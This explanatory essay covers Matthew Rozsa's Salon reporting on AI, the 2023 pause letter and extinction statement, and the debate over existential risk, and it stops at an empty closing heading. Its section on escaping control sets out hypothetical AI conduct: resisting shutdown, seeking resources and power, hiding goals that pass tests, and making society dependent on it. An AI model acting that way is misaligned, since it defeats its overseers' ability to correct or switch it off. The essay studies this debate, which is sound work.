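# Matthew Rozsa's Salon reporting on AI extinction risk and the warnings of 2023

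## Who Matthew Rozsa is and how he reported on AI

Matthew Rozsa is an American journalist. He was a staff writer at Salon, a left-leaning US news and opinion site, from September 2016 through March 2025, according to *Matt Rozsa*, an author note from the political group No Labels. He studied history at Bard College and then at Rutgers University in Newark, where he wrote a master's thesis on Grover Cleveland's 1887 State of the Union message, according to Reason's *Matt Rozsa* page. At Salon he covered politics, culture and social issues, and Salon's *Matthew Rozsa* page now calls him primarily a science journalist, with climate change as his main subject. He won a science journalism fellowship from the Metcalf Institute in 2022. The University of Rhode Island's fellow profile, *Matthew Rozsa*, mentions a history column every two weeks alongside his science and health reporting.

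None of these biographies mentions training in computer science. That is normal for a general science reporter, and it partly explains why Rozsa builds his articles on artificial intelligence (AI) from interviews with specialists. He was working this way in the spring of 2023, when the general press began covering the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

### The vocabulary of the alarm

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human dies. A catastrophe that left a few million survivors with no hope of rebuilding would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction.

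People feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, as it stood in May 2023, gave the standard argument for this fear. Humans dominate other species because human brains have capacities that other animals lack. A machine that surpassed people in general intelligence might therefore be hard or impossible to control. Humanity's fate could then depend on the machine's actions, as the mountain gorilla's fate now depends on people's. The article described the probability of such an outcome as widely debated.

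This argument was years old by 2023, but ordinary people had only recently started using large language models. These AI systems learn from very large amounts of text and produce language by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Halpern (2023), in *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*, reported that it had a million users within five days and a hundred million a month within two months. Google, Microsoft and Meta soon had rival products. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model, and the pace of improvement itself became news. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported both public warnings from those months: an open letter in March that asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and a one-sentence statement on 30 May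 that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Much of the coverage, though, dealt with harms AI was already causing. The Columbia Journalism Review gathered several cases from other outlets. One chatbot offered a reporter methods of suicide with little prompting. ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about an American law professor and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. The press also contributed to the hype around chatbots. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined company websites, prominent technologists' blog posts and interviews, and *New York Times* articles, and traced the hype to privileged insiders and a media frenzy that fed each other. Writers who took up AI that spring had a large audience and many confident people to quote.

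### The deepfake article of April 2023

Rozsa came to the subject of AI as the victim of a deepfake, which is video, audio or an image altered or made with AI to show a person doing or saying something they did not. An anonymous maker used his face and voice to promote the "great replacement", an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created "Dilbert", tweeted the clip on 28 February 2023. Adams had a large and agitated audience at the time because his career was collapsing over a racist video, as McGirt (2023) reported the same day in *‘Dilbert’ creator Scott Adams is dropped by newspapers, syndicator, and book publisher*. More than 50,000 of Adams's followers saw the clip before Twitter removed it, and some of Rozsa's closest friends at first thought it was real.

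Rozsa told this story in *Deepfake videos are so convincing*, published in Salon on 15 April 2023. The article opens with the general danger, names some well-known targets (Donald Trump, Pope Francis, Elon Musk, and Volodymyr Zelensky, shown in a fake video telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender), and then turns to the tweet. Rozsa then asks three people how the technology became so accessible. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who specialises in deepfakes, answered by email, and Sam Gregory, executive director of the human rights organisation WITNESS, answered by direct message. Shawn DuBravac, a writer and consultant on synthetic media, supplied most of the advice for readers.

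Lyu described the laborious way to make a deepfake. To fake a celebrity, the forger collects thousands of images or clips of the person from various angles, in various lighting and with various expressions. The forger feeds these to a deep neural network, a computer model that learns the key features of a face and then generates new pictures of it. For a face swap, the model has to match the target's face to the position, angle and lighting of the face already in the footage. For lip-syncing, it changes only the mouth movements and the voice, so that the target seems to speak the forger's words. Someone may then have to blend the edges and even out the light and colour.

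Gregory said that newer tools needed fewer and fewer images, and that a single photograph or one short audio clip was sometimes enough to simulate a person. Lip-sync and "puppetry" tools, which animate a still picture or a human-looking avatar, were among the easiest to get. Full face swaps in real-life scenes remained hard to do well. They relied on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces fakes and another is trained to tell them from real images. Competition between the two improves the fakes.

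Rozsa does not reconcile the two accounts. Most private citizens would be protected if a fake required thousands of images, but nobody would be if one photograph were enough. Which requirement applies depends on the kind of fake, and the headline's "so convincing" and "so easy to make" combine the quality of one kind with the ease of the other. The clip of Rozsa was probably the easier kind, since it carried the watermark of D-ID, a platform that generates video with AI. It still fooled his friends, which is decent evidence, though from a single case, that an easily made fake can be good enough.

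Rozsa also makes a technical slip when he writes that text-to-image tools such as Dall-E and Midjourney are less sophisticated than GANs. By 2023, diffusion, the newer method behind Dall-E 2, had overtaken GANs in image quality. None of the three experts makes Rozsa's claim in the passages he quotes.

The sources partly disagreed about remedies. DuBravac told readers to check where a video came from, look for the same material from other sources and watch for inconsistencies in form or content. The fake clip of Rozsa, for example, had him call a Jewish place of worship a "church". Other signs are mouths that do not quite match the words and heads that blend badly into the background. DuBravac conceded that most people cannot reliably detect a competent fake. He expected platforms to eventually make users declare that they had a legal right to the footage they were manipulating.

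Gregory also listed visual flaws: distorted hands, waxy skin, impossible shadows and garbled lettering. But Gregory warned against relying on any of them, because each new generation of tools removes the flaws of the last. For example, people once believed that deepfakes did not blink, but later ones did. Gregory wanted the burden to fall on the companies that build and distribute the technology, which should watermark synthetic material and develop ways to trace its origin that survive as a file passes between platforms. Gregory also wanted journalists to keep up with what was easy to fake and tell the public.

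The clip that prompted the article had a watermark, but it was faint and tucked into a corner, and many viewers still believed what they saw. A visible mark helps only those who notice it and know what it means. Gregory proposes going beyond a logo, with provenance data that stays attached to the file and detection tools to read it. Rozsa does not draw the comparison, but his experience seems to support this approach more than telling people to look harder. Adams himself died in January 2026, and Sommer's *Dilbert Creator’s AI Resurrection Not So Comic for His Family* describes AI video imitations of him that appeared online the following month.

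The piece holds up well as service journalism. Rozsa identifies every specialist by name and position, so readers can look them up and judge their competence. Written interviews also let the experts phrase technical points exactly, and the explanations of face-swapping and lip-syncing are clear enough for someone who has never heard of either. Rozsa is open about his own stake as a victim, and he could also supply facts that an outside reporter might have missed, such as the watermark and the wrong word for a synagogue.

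The article offers little evidence for its headline's claim that deepfakes "pose a political threat". Its only figure for the reach of any deepfake is the 50,000 people who saw the clip of Rozsa. It doesn't indicate how many deepfakes were in circulation, what share of them concerned politics or whether any had changed a vote or a belief. It reports that the fake Zelensky video "attempted to dupe" Ukrainians, but not whether it duped any. It mentions research on how badly people detect fakes without naming a study, and includes no comment from Adams, Twitter or D-ID. It also predicts that many others would soon suffer what Rozsa had suffered "if current trends continue", but provides no measurement of those trends.

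No one in the article argues against its main claim. All three specialists work on synthetic media professionally, and people who specialise in a danger are seldom the first to call it exaggerated. A sceptic might have pointed out that an old video with a false caption misleads people just as well and needs no AI. Gregory comes closest to dissenting. He thought realistic full-face fakes in complex scenes were still too difficult to be a likely tool of deception in, for example, local politics. That remark conflicts with the headline, and Rozsa, to his credit, quotes it in full, but he presents it as a tip for journalists on what to watch for. The article closes with a harm that Lyu knew at first hand, pornographic fakes of former partners, most of them women. This is a stronger example of present damage than any of the political ones.

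Lyu's university, the University at Buffalo, then published a press notice about the interview. The notice, *Deepfake videos are so convincing* (2023), states that Lyu considers the manipulation of faces the most unsettling technique of all. In the article, that judgement is Rozsa's, in a sentence that leads up to Lyu's explanation of face-swapping. The misattribution did no harm here, but it is an easy mistake to make with articles that alternate between the writer's commentary and the specialist's testimony from line to line.

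### Rozsa's other articles on AI

Rozsa's second substantial piece on the subject, Salon's *Is DeepSeek really better for the environment than ChatGPT and Gemini?*, came almost two years later, on 30 January 2025. It considered a Chinese chatbot whose makers said that it ran at a fraction of its rivals' cost. It is constructed like the earlier piece but improves on it by including a source who disputes the premise. David Rolnick, a computer scientist at McGill University, told Rozsa that there was almost no information about either DeepSeek or ChatGPT, so any figures for their environmental impact were speculation, and that a massive difference between them was unlikely. He thought that how much people used such systems mattered more than which one they chose. Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, wanted regulators to question the demand forecasts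 that energy companies were using to justify new gas plants.

Rozsa's own claims are again bolder than those of the specialists he quotes. After reporting Rolnick's warning that nobody has the numbers, he urges policymakers to acknowledge that AI could develop "without a catastrophic carbon footprint". He also writes, without naming a source for either figure, that DeepSeek caused market losses of at least $1.2 trillion and that the energy use of American data centres will double or triple by 2028. Giving the quoted specialists more weight than Rozsa's own prose is the safest way to read both articles.

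Only one other AI article under Rozsa's byline can be confirmed, and its date is approximate. Salon's *Topic* page for the tag "AI" lists "Trump wants artificial intelligence" without a date, next to an item on cyber threats for 2019. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, so the article probably dates from that month. Salon's *Death seems “kind of arbitrary”* (16 December 2024) covers a related subject, the hope of escaping death by scanning the brain into digital form.

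AI was thus a sideline for Rozsa. QOSHE's *Matthew Rozsa* page, an aggregator's list of his work, shows 50 articles between 22 November 2024 and the end of January 2025, 49 of them for Salon. Only the DeepSeek article is about AI, while more than half are about climate or space. He was publishing about five Salon articles a week, a pace that suits emailed questions and leaves little time to look for data or a dissenting expert.

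The proportion was similar when interest in ChatGPT was at its height. On Salon's *Topic* page for "Artificial Intelligence" that runs up to the spring of 2023, the deepfake article is Rozsa's only entry among about two dozen. Gary N. Smith and Jeffrey Lee Funk, two regular critics of AI hype, together wrote eight, with titles such as "The ChatGPT grift". The only entry about superintelligence destroying humanity is the philosopher Émile P. Torres's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth?*, published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released.

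## The two warnings of 2023 and what their signatures show

The first of the two warnings reached the press on 29 March 2023, seventeen days before Salon ran Rozsa's deepfake article. Both were short public statements with long lists of signatories. News desks like such lists because apparent agreement among hundreds of experts makes a story without anyone having to judge the argument. It is harder to find out how much the experts agreed on, but two students asked signatories of the first warning.

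### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, starting immediately. The institute, a think tank whose president is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) physicist Max Tegmark, has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies could not arrange this pause quickly.

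The institute's main reason was that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them and risk losing control of civilisation. Propaganda and unemployment were familiar worries, while replacement and loss of control came from the argument about existential risk. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and "existential" appears only in titles in its notes.

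During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which would put the burden of proof on the developer. The institute did not describe a test for whether a system met that standard. Other AI research could continue. Developers and policymakers were to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make someone liable for harm caused by AI and fund safety research. They were also to introduce watermarks and provenance systems, the remedy that Sam Gregory recommended to Rozsa that April.

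The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggests using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for power and pausing runs above some threshold, but it gives no figure. The institute admitted that its wider reforms would take longer than six months. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists and government experts agreed rules for recombinant DNA research after a halt to experiments. Scientists in that field had called the halt themselves, however, whereas most signatories of the pause letter were asking others to stop.

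The best-known signatories were Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour); Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A PDF the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May lists about a hundred prominent signatories. Three were research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and one of the three had co-founded the institute. Nobody on the list worked at OpenAI or its rival Anthropic. The list also includes several physicists, a professor of molecular evolution and a children's book author. Bengio and Russell had advised on the text, but the other signatories, according to the FAQ, first learned of the letter when someone asked them to sign it.

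Counts of the signatures vary widely. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 two days later. In its FAQ, also dated 31 March, the institute claims over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Those numbers cannot fit the Reuters total unless the institute updated the page afterwards, as its disclaimer allows. The PDF gives 27,565 for 5 May, and the institute's web page now shows 31,810. Yet Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, put the total above 50,000 in under two months. They do not explain their figure, which perhaps included submissions that the institute had not yet checked or later rejected.

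Some of the early signatures were fake. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that those of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates were fakes. The institute had removed them and tightened its vetting, he said, but Altman's name then appeared again. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* passed on a report that the fakes also included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute blamed people who had shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended, which let others maliciously add names before it was ready. This explains the timing better than it explains why strangers could add other people's names at all. The institute vouched only for the names at the top of the list, so those are much stronger evidence than the total number of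 signatures.

### The researchers who objected

The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and a note to that sentence cites twelve works. Within days, four researchers whose work it cited had complained, Reuters reported. Margaret Mitchell, who formerly oversaw ethical AI research at Google, said the letter took questionable ideas for granted in a way that suited the institute's supporters. She said ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Emily Bender, a linguist and Mitchell's co-author on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models, called some of the claims "unhinged". Timnit Gebru, another co-author, also criticised the letter.

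Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had argued in her paper that AI already in use could influence decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She also called it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about untruth after reports of rising misinformation on Twitter, which he owned.

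Tegmark replied that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question. That defence doesn't work for *Stochastic Parrots*. Its four authors issued a joint response, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them objecting to talk of imagined "powerful digital minds" with "human-competitive intelligence". The second phrase comes from the sentence they supposedly endorsed. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that harm from AI is "real and present", that people and corporations cause it, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

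The Future of Life Institute responded in its FAQ that it cared about present harms too, and listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to workers, weapons and environmental damage. It called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive" and cited its support for measures including the European Union's AI Act. The letter's passages on propaganda, jobs and liability partly support this response. But the letter contains nothing about discrimination or bias, which many of the critics had spent their careers on, so they had reason to feel that the institute had been late to consider them.

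Other critics suspected that Musk wanted to slow a competitor. He had co-founded OpenAI and left it on poor terms in 2018. PC Gamer reported that his foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Tegmark called the suspicion "hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Even if Musk's motives were bad, we could infer little from them about why Bengio or Russell signed.

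### Why people signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wanted to know what the less famous signatories thought. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, then nearly every early signatory at MIT, since mail from a fellow MIT address was likely to arrive. They sent 143 emails, and 37 people took part. They spoke to 21 of them, and the others answered written questions.

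Hardly anyone signed in the hope of getting a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a Rice University computer scientist on the institute's list of prominent names, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, a South African AI researcher, was happier with the letter. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that on average its sentiment matched his own.

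They signed to get attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought they, unlike a thousand signatures, could make a difference. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, some from industry, said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Everyone who contributed thought that AI development was going too fast and that the free market could not be fully trusted with AI.

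Most of their fears were about existing AI. Companies were releasing systems that nobody could interpret, which Winfield called "just bad engineering". Others mentioned persuasive falsehoods, phishing, cloned voices in fake kidnappings, emotional attachment to chatbots and lost jobs. According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to pursue it.

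The study had a very small sample and, in its own words, "unabashed sampling bias". Three quarters of the people who were contacted did not respond. The study gives no number for the "large majority", and the interviews followed weeks of public criticism, when signatories might have wanted to distance themselves from the letter's more dramatic passages. The study therefore can't establish what share of some 30,000 signatories feared for human survival, but it does show that some serious people signed a text they largely rejected. The institute had likewise written in its FAQ that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent" and that this was fine.

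### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, gave its signatories far less to disagree with. Its *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long. In it, the center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

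Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the statement short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks or about what to do. Hendrycks said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also said, in Meyer (2023), *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that people might object to small details in a longer text. He had seen this happen two months earlier, because the pause letter also cited his work. He was the only cited researcher in the Reuters story who defended that letter.

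More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release. This time they included the chief executives of the leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, had also signed. The third, LeCun, had not. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leaders from Meta had signed. Musk and Wozniak had not signed either. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and Altman and Gates, whose names pranksters had put on the pause letter, did sign this statement.

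Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance about where to pause. Meyer remarked that the 22-word statement hardly had more nuance, but it did drop the pause. He suspected that the lack of detail attracted people like Altman, since the sentence made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. I would put it less strongly, because Altman had also told the Senate that he wanted government regulation, and he supported licences for makers of the largest models. Still, signing required little of him. Hinton had quit his job at Google that month, he said, so that he could speak more freely, which makes his signature better evidence of conviction.

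Bender repeated the objection she had made to the pause letter, that people should worry about the harm corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet". The Center for AI Safety replied in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that extinction was one risk among several, along with misinformation, bias and cyberattacks, and that legal liability for developers would help with many of them. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, soon shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

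### How Bruce Schneier read the sentence

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, signed the extinction statement and was then surprised by the headlines. Two days after the statement's release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously without panicking, and he had believed that the statement said so. He considered spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He concluded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

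The sentence allows something close to his reading. It places the dangers alongside each other as priorities, without implying that they are equally likely or equally deadly. A pandemic or a nuclear war could be a disaster for society and leave most people alive, so a reader who starts from those examples will think of AI as another danger of that sort, while one who starts from the opening words will think of everyone dying. Hendrycks, who endorsed the same 22 words as Schneier, plainly meant the death of everyone. He told ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction".

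The center's press release went further than the sentence, saying that the coalition was "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems, which signatures can't do. Many of the signers, such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben, also had no special knowledge of AI. McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years ago and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. That is a sensible reason to sign, but it doesn't add to what is known about neural networks.

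### What a signature can prove

The pause letter called for a specific action, so anyone could check later whether the laboratories had stopped, or object to the length of the pause, the threshold or the role of governments. The extinction statement ranked a risk, which gave laboratories nothing to comply with or violate. Disagreements over the letter therefore emerged at once, among its supporters as well as its critics, while those over the statement stayed mostly hidden until someone like Schneier wrote a blog post.

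A genuine signature proves that a person was willing to endorse certain words in public, but not how likely that person thought the disaster was. Somebody who shared Koppel's 1% figure could sign the extinction statement, and so could somebody who thought extinction more likely than not. Schneier signed it while believing there was no such risk at all. A signature also doesn't show how the signatory thinks the disaster would happen. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial, error and reward), signed both documents. He had told Struckman that he worried about propagandists using AI and about systems that pursue the goal as written when their makers wanted something else. Only the second worry leads naturally to a loss of control, and his signature doesn't show how far he thought it led.

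Signatures are also poor evidence of support for a policy. The extinction statement contains no policy, and some signatories of the pause letter, which contains a detailed one, thought it unrealistic or wrong. A reporter who writes that thousands of experts demanded a pause describes the letter accurately but probably misrepresents the views of many who signed it.

Hendrycks made a more modest claim to Roose, which the signatures do support. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many others were worried in private. The more than 350 checked names, including three heads of leading laboratories, show that concern about the most severe risks was no longer confined to a fringe. They cannot show whether it was the majority view, because a list of signatories doesn't measure how many others would have refused to sign.

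## What Rozsa reported about the extinction threat, and the voices on each side

Salon's topic listing up to the spring of 2023 shows no article by Rozsa on AI as a threat to human survival, and no later one has been found. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian of human extinction, presented the argument to Salon's readers in essays that the site labelled as commentary. In August 2022 Torres wrote that a superintelligence might destroy all life on Earth, but in June 2023 Torres told readers to be wary of people who had just warned of something very similar. The two essays raise many of the questions that researchers were debating elsewhere in 2023.

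### How a machine could escape control

Torres's 2022 essay in Salon starts from the claim that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence. A 2020 study had counted at least 72 projects openly trying to build AGI. Torres thought the step from AGI to superintelligence might be very small, because a system that can improve its own problem-solving has a reason to do so whatever its goal is.

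Suppose the machine's makers give it a single goal, world peace. It might launch every nuclear weapon, since a planet without people has no wars. If they then add a rule against destroying all life, it might put everyone in suspended animation or lobotomise them. However many rules they add, readers can keep finding gaps. Torres concludes that nobody could ever be sure the list of rules was complete.

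The machine would also acquire aims that nobody gave it. If it can reason about how its plan might fail, it will work out that people could switch it off, and staying on is useful for almost any goal. Resources are also useful for almost any goal, so a machine told to cure cancer might turn the planet into cancer laboratories. It could do all this without consciousness or malice. Torres says the machine would "want" its goal only in the sense that a spellchecker "wants" to correct misspelled words.

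The point about shutdown is the hardest to dismiss, because it depends only on a machine having a goal and being able to plan. The world peace example is less convincing now, because a large language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and can explain why nobody who asks for peace wants a nuclear war. But a system can represent what people mean without acting on it, so the worry remains, though it is now about training rather than badly worded wishes. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them, and it might learn a goal that matches theirs in every test but differs elsewhere.

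Torres is least convincing on why people couldn't simply switch the AI off. The essay imagines a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, so that a minute would feel like about two years to it. But that speed is an assumption, and faster thinking wouldn't speed up the rest of the world. Experiments, deliveries and persuading people would take as long as they do now. Torres suggests that the machine might use its time to shuffle electrons in its hardware to influence nearby devices, and adds, "Who knows?"

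Dependence is a better answer than speed. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told ABC News that AI's efficiency could force businesses everywhere to adopt it and leave the global economy in its power. In an interview that the University of Cambridge (2023), then his employer, published that November, machine learning researcher David Krueger also warned that AI could become harder to govern as it became part of key functions of society. If hospitals, banks and power grids all ran on one system, even one that wasn't cunning, people might see that it was misbehaving but be unable to switch it off because they depended on it.

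Torres also argued that even a low probability of annihilation should alarm us, because risk is probability multiplied by consequences, and the consequences would be bad enough to make it a "sky-high risk". But anyone could make the same argument against almost any technology by inventing a small probability that it will annihilate us. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a proposed remedy would work. Torres leaned towards halting all research aimed at AGI but would have considered strict regulation instead. A halt would have gone well beyond what the pause letter requested seven months later.

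### Why researchers had not answered

In *Facing ai extinction*, an essay for *New Scientist*, Krueger (2023) recalls that he knew the old arguments that AI systems would "insatiably seek power and resist shutdown", but assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. He wrote the essay shortly after the White House press secretary laughed at a question about whether AI would kill everyone on Earth.

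Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that when he went to study under Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, nobody was really thinking about the problem. For most of his time in the field, he said, human extinction was a taboo subject, and researchers feared that discussing it would damage their careers. His account is a good reason not to treat the field's long silence as a rebuttal, but it isn't evidence that the argument is correct, since a taboo can also protect bad ideas from criticism.

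Hendrycks told ABC News that without much international coordination the end of humanity would be "more likely than not". According to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview by a sceptic, Krueger takes the same view if governments do not change course. These are personal judgements about how likely it is that every step of the argument holds, since the steps themselves don't produce a number.

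### The demand for a concrete scenario

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, said in 2023 that he was not very worried about extinction for the time being because the scenarios were not very concrete. A professor of AI made a similar complaint in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*. The professor was willing to work on reducing any such risk, but thought that a sentence like the Center for AI Safety's was bound to cause alarm and that its authors should explain what they feared. The signatories would have struggled to give a joint explanation because, as the Columbia Journalism Review observed, they did not necessarily agree on what the threat was.

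Hendrycks offered ABC News his own scenarios. Besides economic dependence, he suggested that somebody might ask a future AI system for instructions on making a biological weapon, or that AI might worsen the spread of false information. The weapon could kill enormous numbers of people, but killing everyone is far harder than killing most people, because humans are numerous, adaptable and scattered across the planet. Dependence takes power away from people without necessarily killing anyone, and false information would mainly make other dangers harder to handle. These concrete scenarios would need something more to cause extinction. His rogue superintelligence scenario leads to extinction directly, but it is vague about how that would happen.

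Those who take the danger seriously reply that vagueness is to be expected, because a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without being able to predict a single move. Torres similarly wrote that people might not be smart enough to work out all the ways a superintelligence could prevent its own shutdown. This is reasonable, but the chess comparison assumes that the machine is already an opponent, and the doubters question whether it would ever become one.

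Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* examines what would have to happen for rogue AI to become a realistic threat. Its authors consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely but not impossible. They note that AI researchers are far from agreeing that superintelligence can exist, and that it is hard even to define because intelligence takes many forms. The problem of defining it seems the weaker objection, because a machine would not have to beat people at everything to be dangerous. Beating them at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers might be enough.

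The same authors accept that people could cause massive death by misusing AI that falls well short of superintelligence, as in Hendrycks's example of a biological weapon. The two sides are therefore fairly close on the most concrete scenario, and much of their disagreement is over whether the AI itself would become an adversary.

Yann LeCun of Meta was sure AI would not take over. He argued in 2023 that people who feared this were projecting human nature onto machines, and he thought it premature to discuss making human-level AI safe when nobody had a design for it. The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that he had criticised Anthropic's Dario Amodei, one of the executives who warn about AGI.

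LeCun's point about human nature rebuts the film version of the threat, in which robots resent their masters, but not Krueger's, in which a machine seeks power because power helps with whatever task it has. LeCun's point about design is stronger. Engineers made airliners safe by building aircraft, watching them fail and correcting the faults, not by reasoning about flight in general. Krueger's side can answer that this works only while failures are small enough to survive, and that an AI, unlike an aircraft, might resist correction.

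A larger group took LeCun's side. Fortune (2023) reported in July that more than 1,370 people, including company founders and academics, had signed an open letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'". They declared that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people got the critical decisions about its development right. Their signatures prove no more than those on the extinction statement. Since their optimism depends on getting those decisions right, they also ought to explain how bad the results could be if people get them wrong.

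### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics focused less on the probability of extinction than on the political effects of discussing it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, was among those who said such discussion drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported critics' examples of that harm, including exploited labour, stolen data and the climate damage from running the systems.

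Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the most careful version of this complaint in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the extinction statement. They thought that the greatest risks came from the people who control a technology. Schneier quoted their main argument and agreed with it in the post where he regretted signing. The three writers supposed that most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and would take a significant scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. They argued that society should therefore give more weight to urgent risks, since existing systems were already causing concentrated harm.

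This depends heavily on timing. The statement's signatories did not have to say when they expected runaway AI, and if nobody can anticipate the necessary advance, nobody can be confident that it is far away. Torres had made that point in 2022, arguing that even if superintelligence was distant or impossible, "we don't know that for sure". The argument from urgency also gets weaker each time the systems improve. It is still sensible to address definite harm to identifiable people without waiting for a speculative question to be settled.

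In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks called on industry and governments to confront the threat to human existence "as we grapple with immediate AI risks", among which he counted misinformation and malicious use. He said that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He also said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should put the same effort into AI. These comparisons make the case about AI look firmer than it was. Governments knew what influenza and atomic bombs could do because both had already killed people on a huge scale, whereas the danger from a rogue superintelligence was still an inference.

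Torres did not believe the two causes could share so easily. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) quotes edited tweets from the day of the statement. Torres wrote that the elite cared about extinction because it would affect them, while lesser disasters that hurt marginalised people "don't get signatures like this". Marginalised people would die with everyone else if AGI killed us all, Torres argued, but they would also lose if money went into preventing hypothetical disasters, because society would go on ignoring these people.

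That claim needs evidence that one cause gained by taking money or attention from the other. Signing a statement takes almost no effort, so the statement by itself diverted little of either. But legislatures have limited time, and the two causes could compete for it. Competition would be strongest over measures that address only one kind of danger, such as a ban on superintelligence or a rule against biased hiring software. Independent audits of AI systems could serve both causes.

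### Torres against the statement's backers

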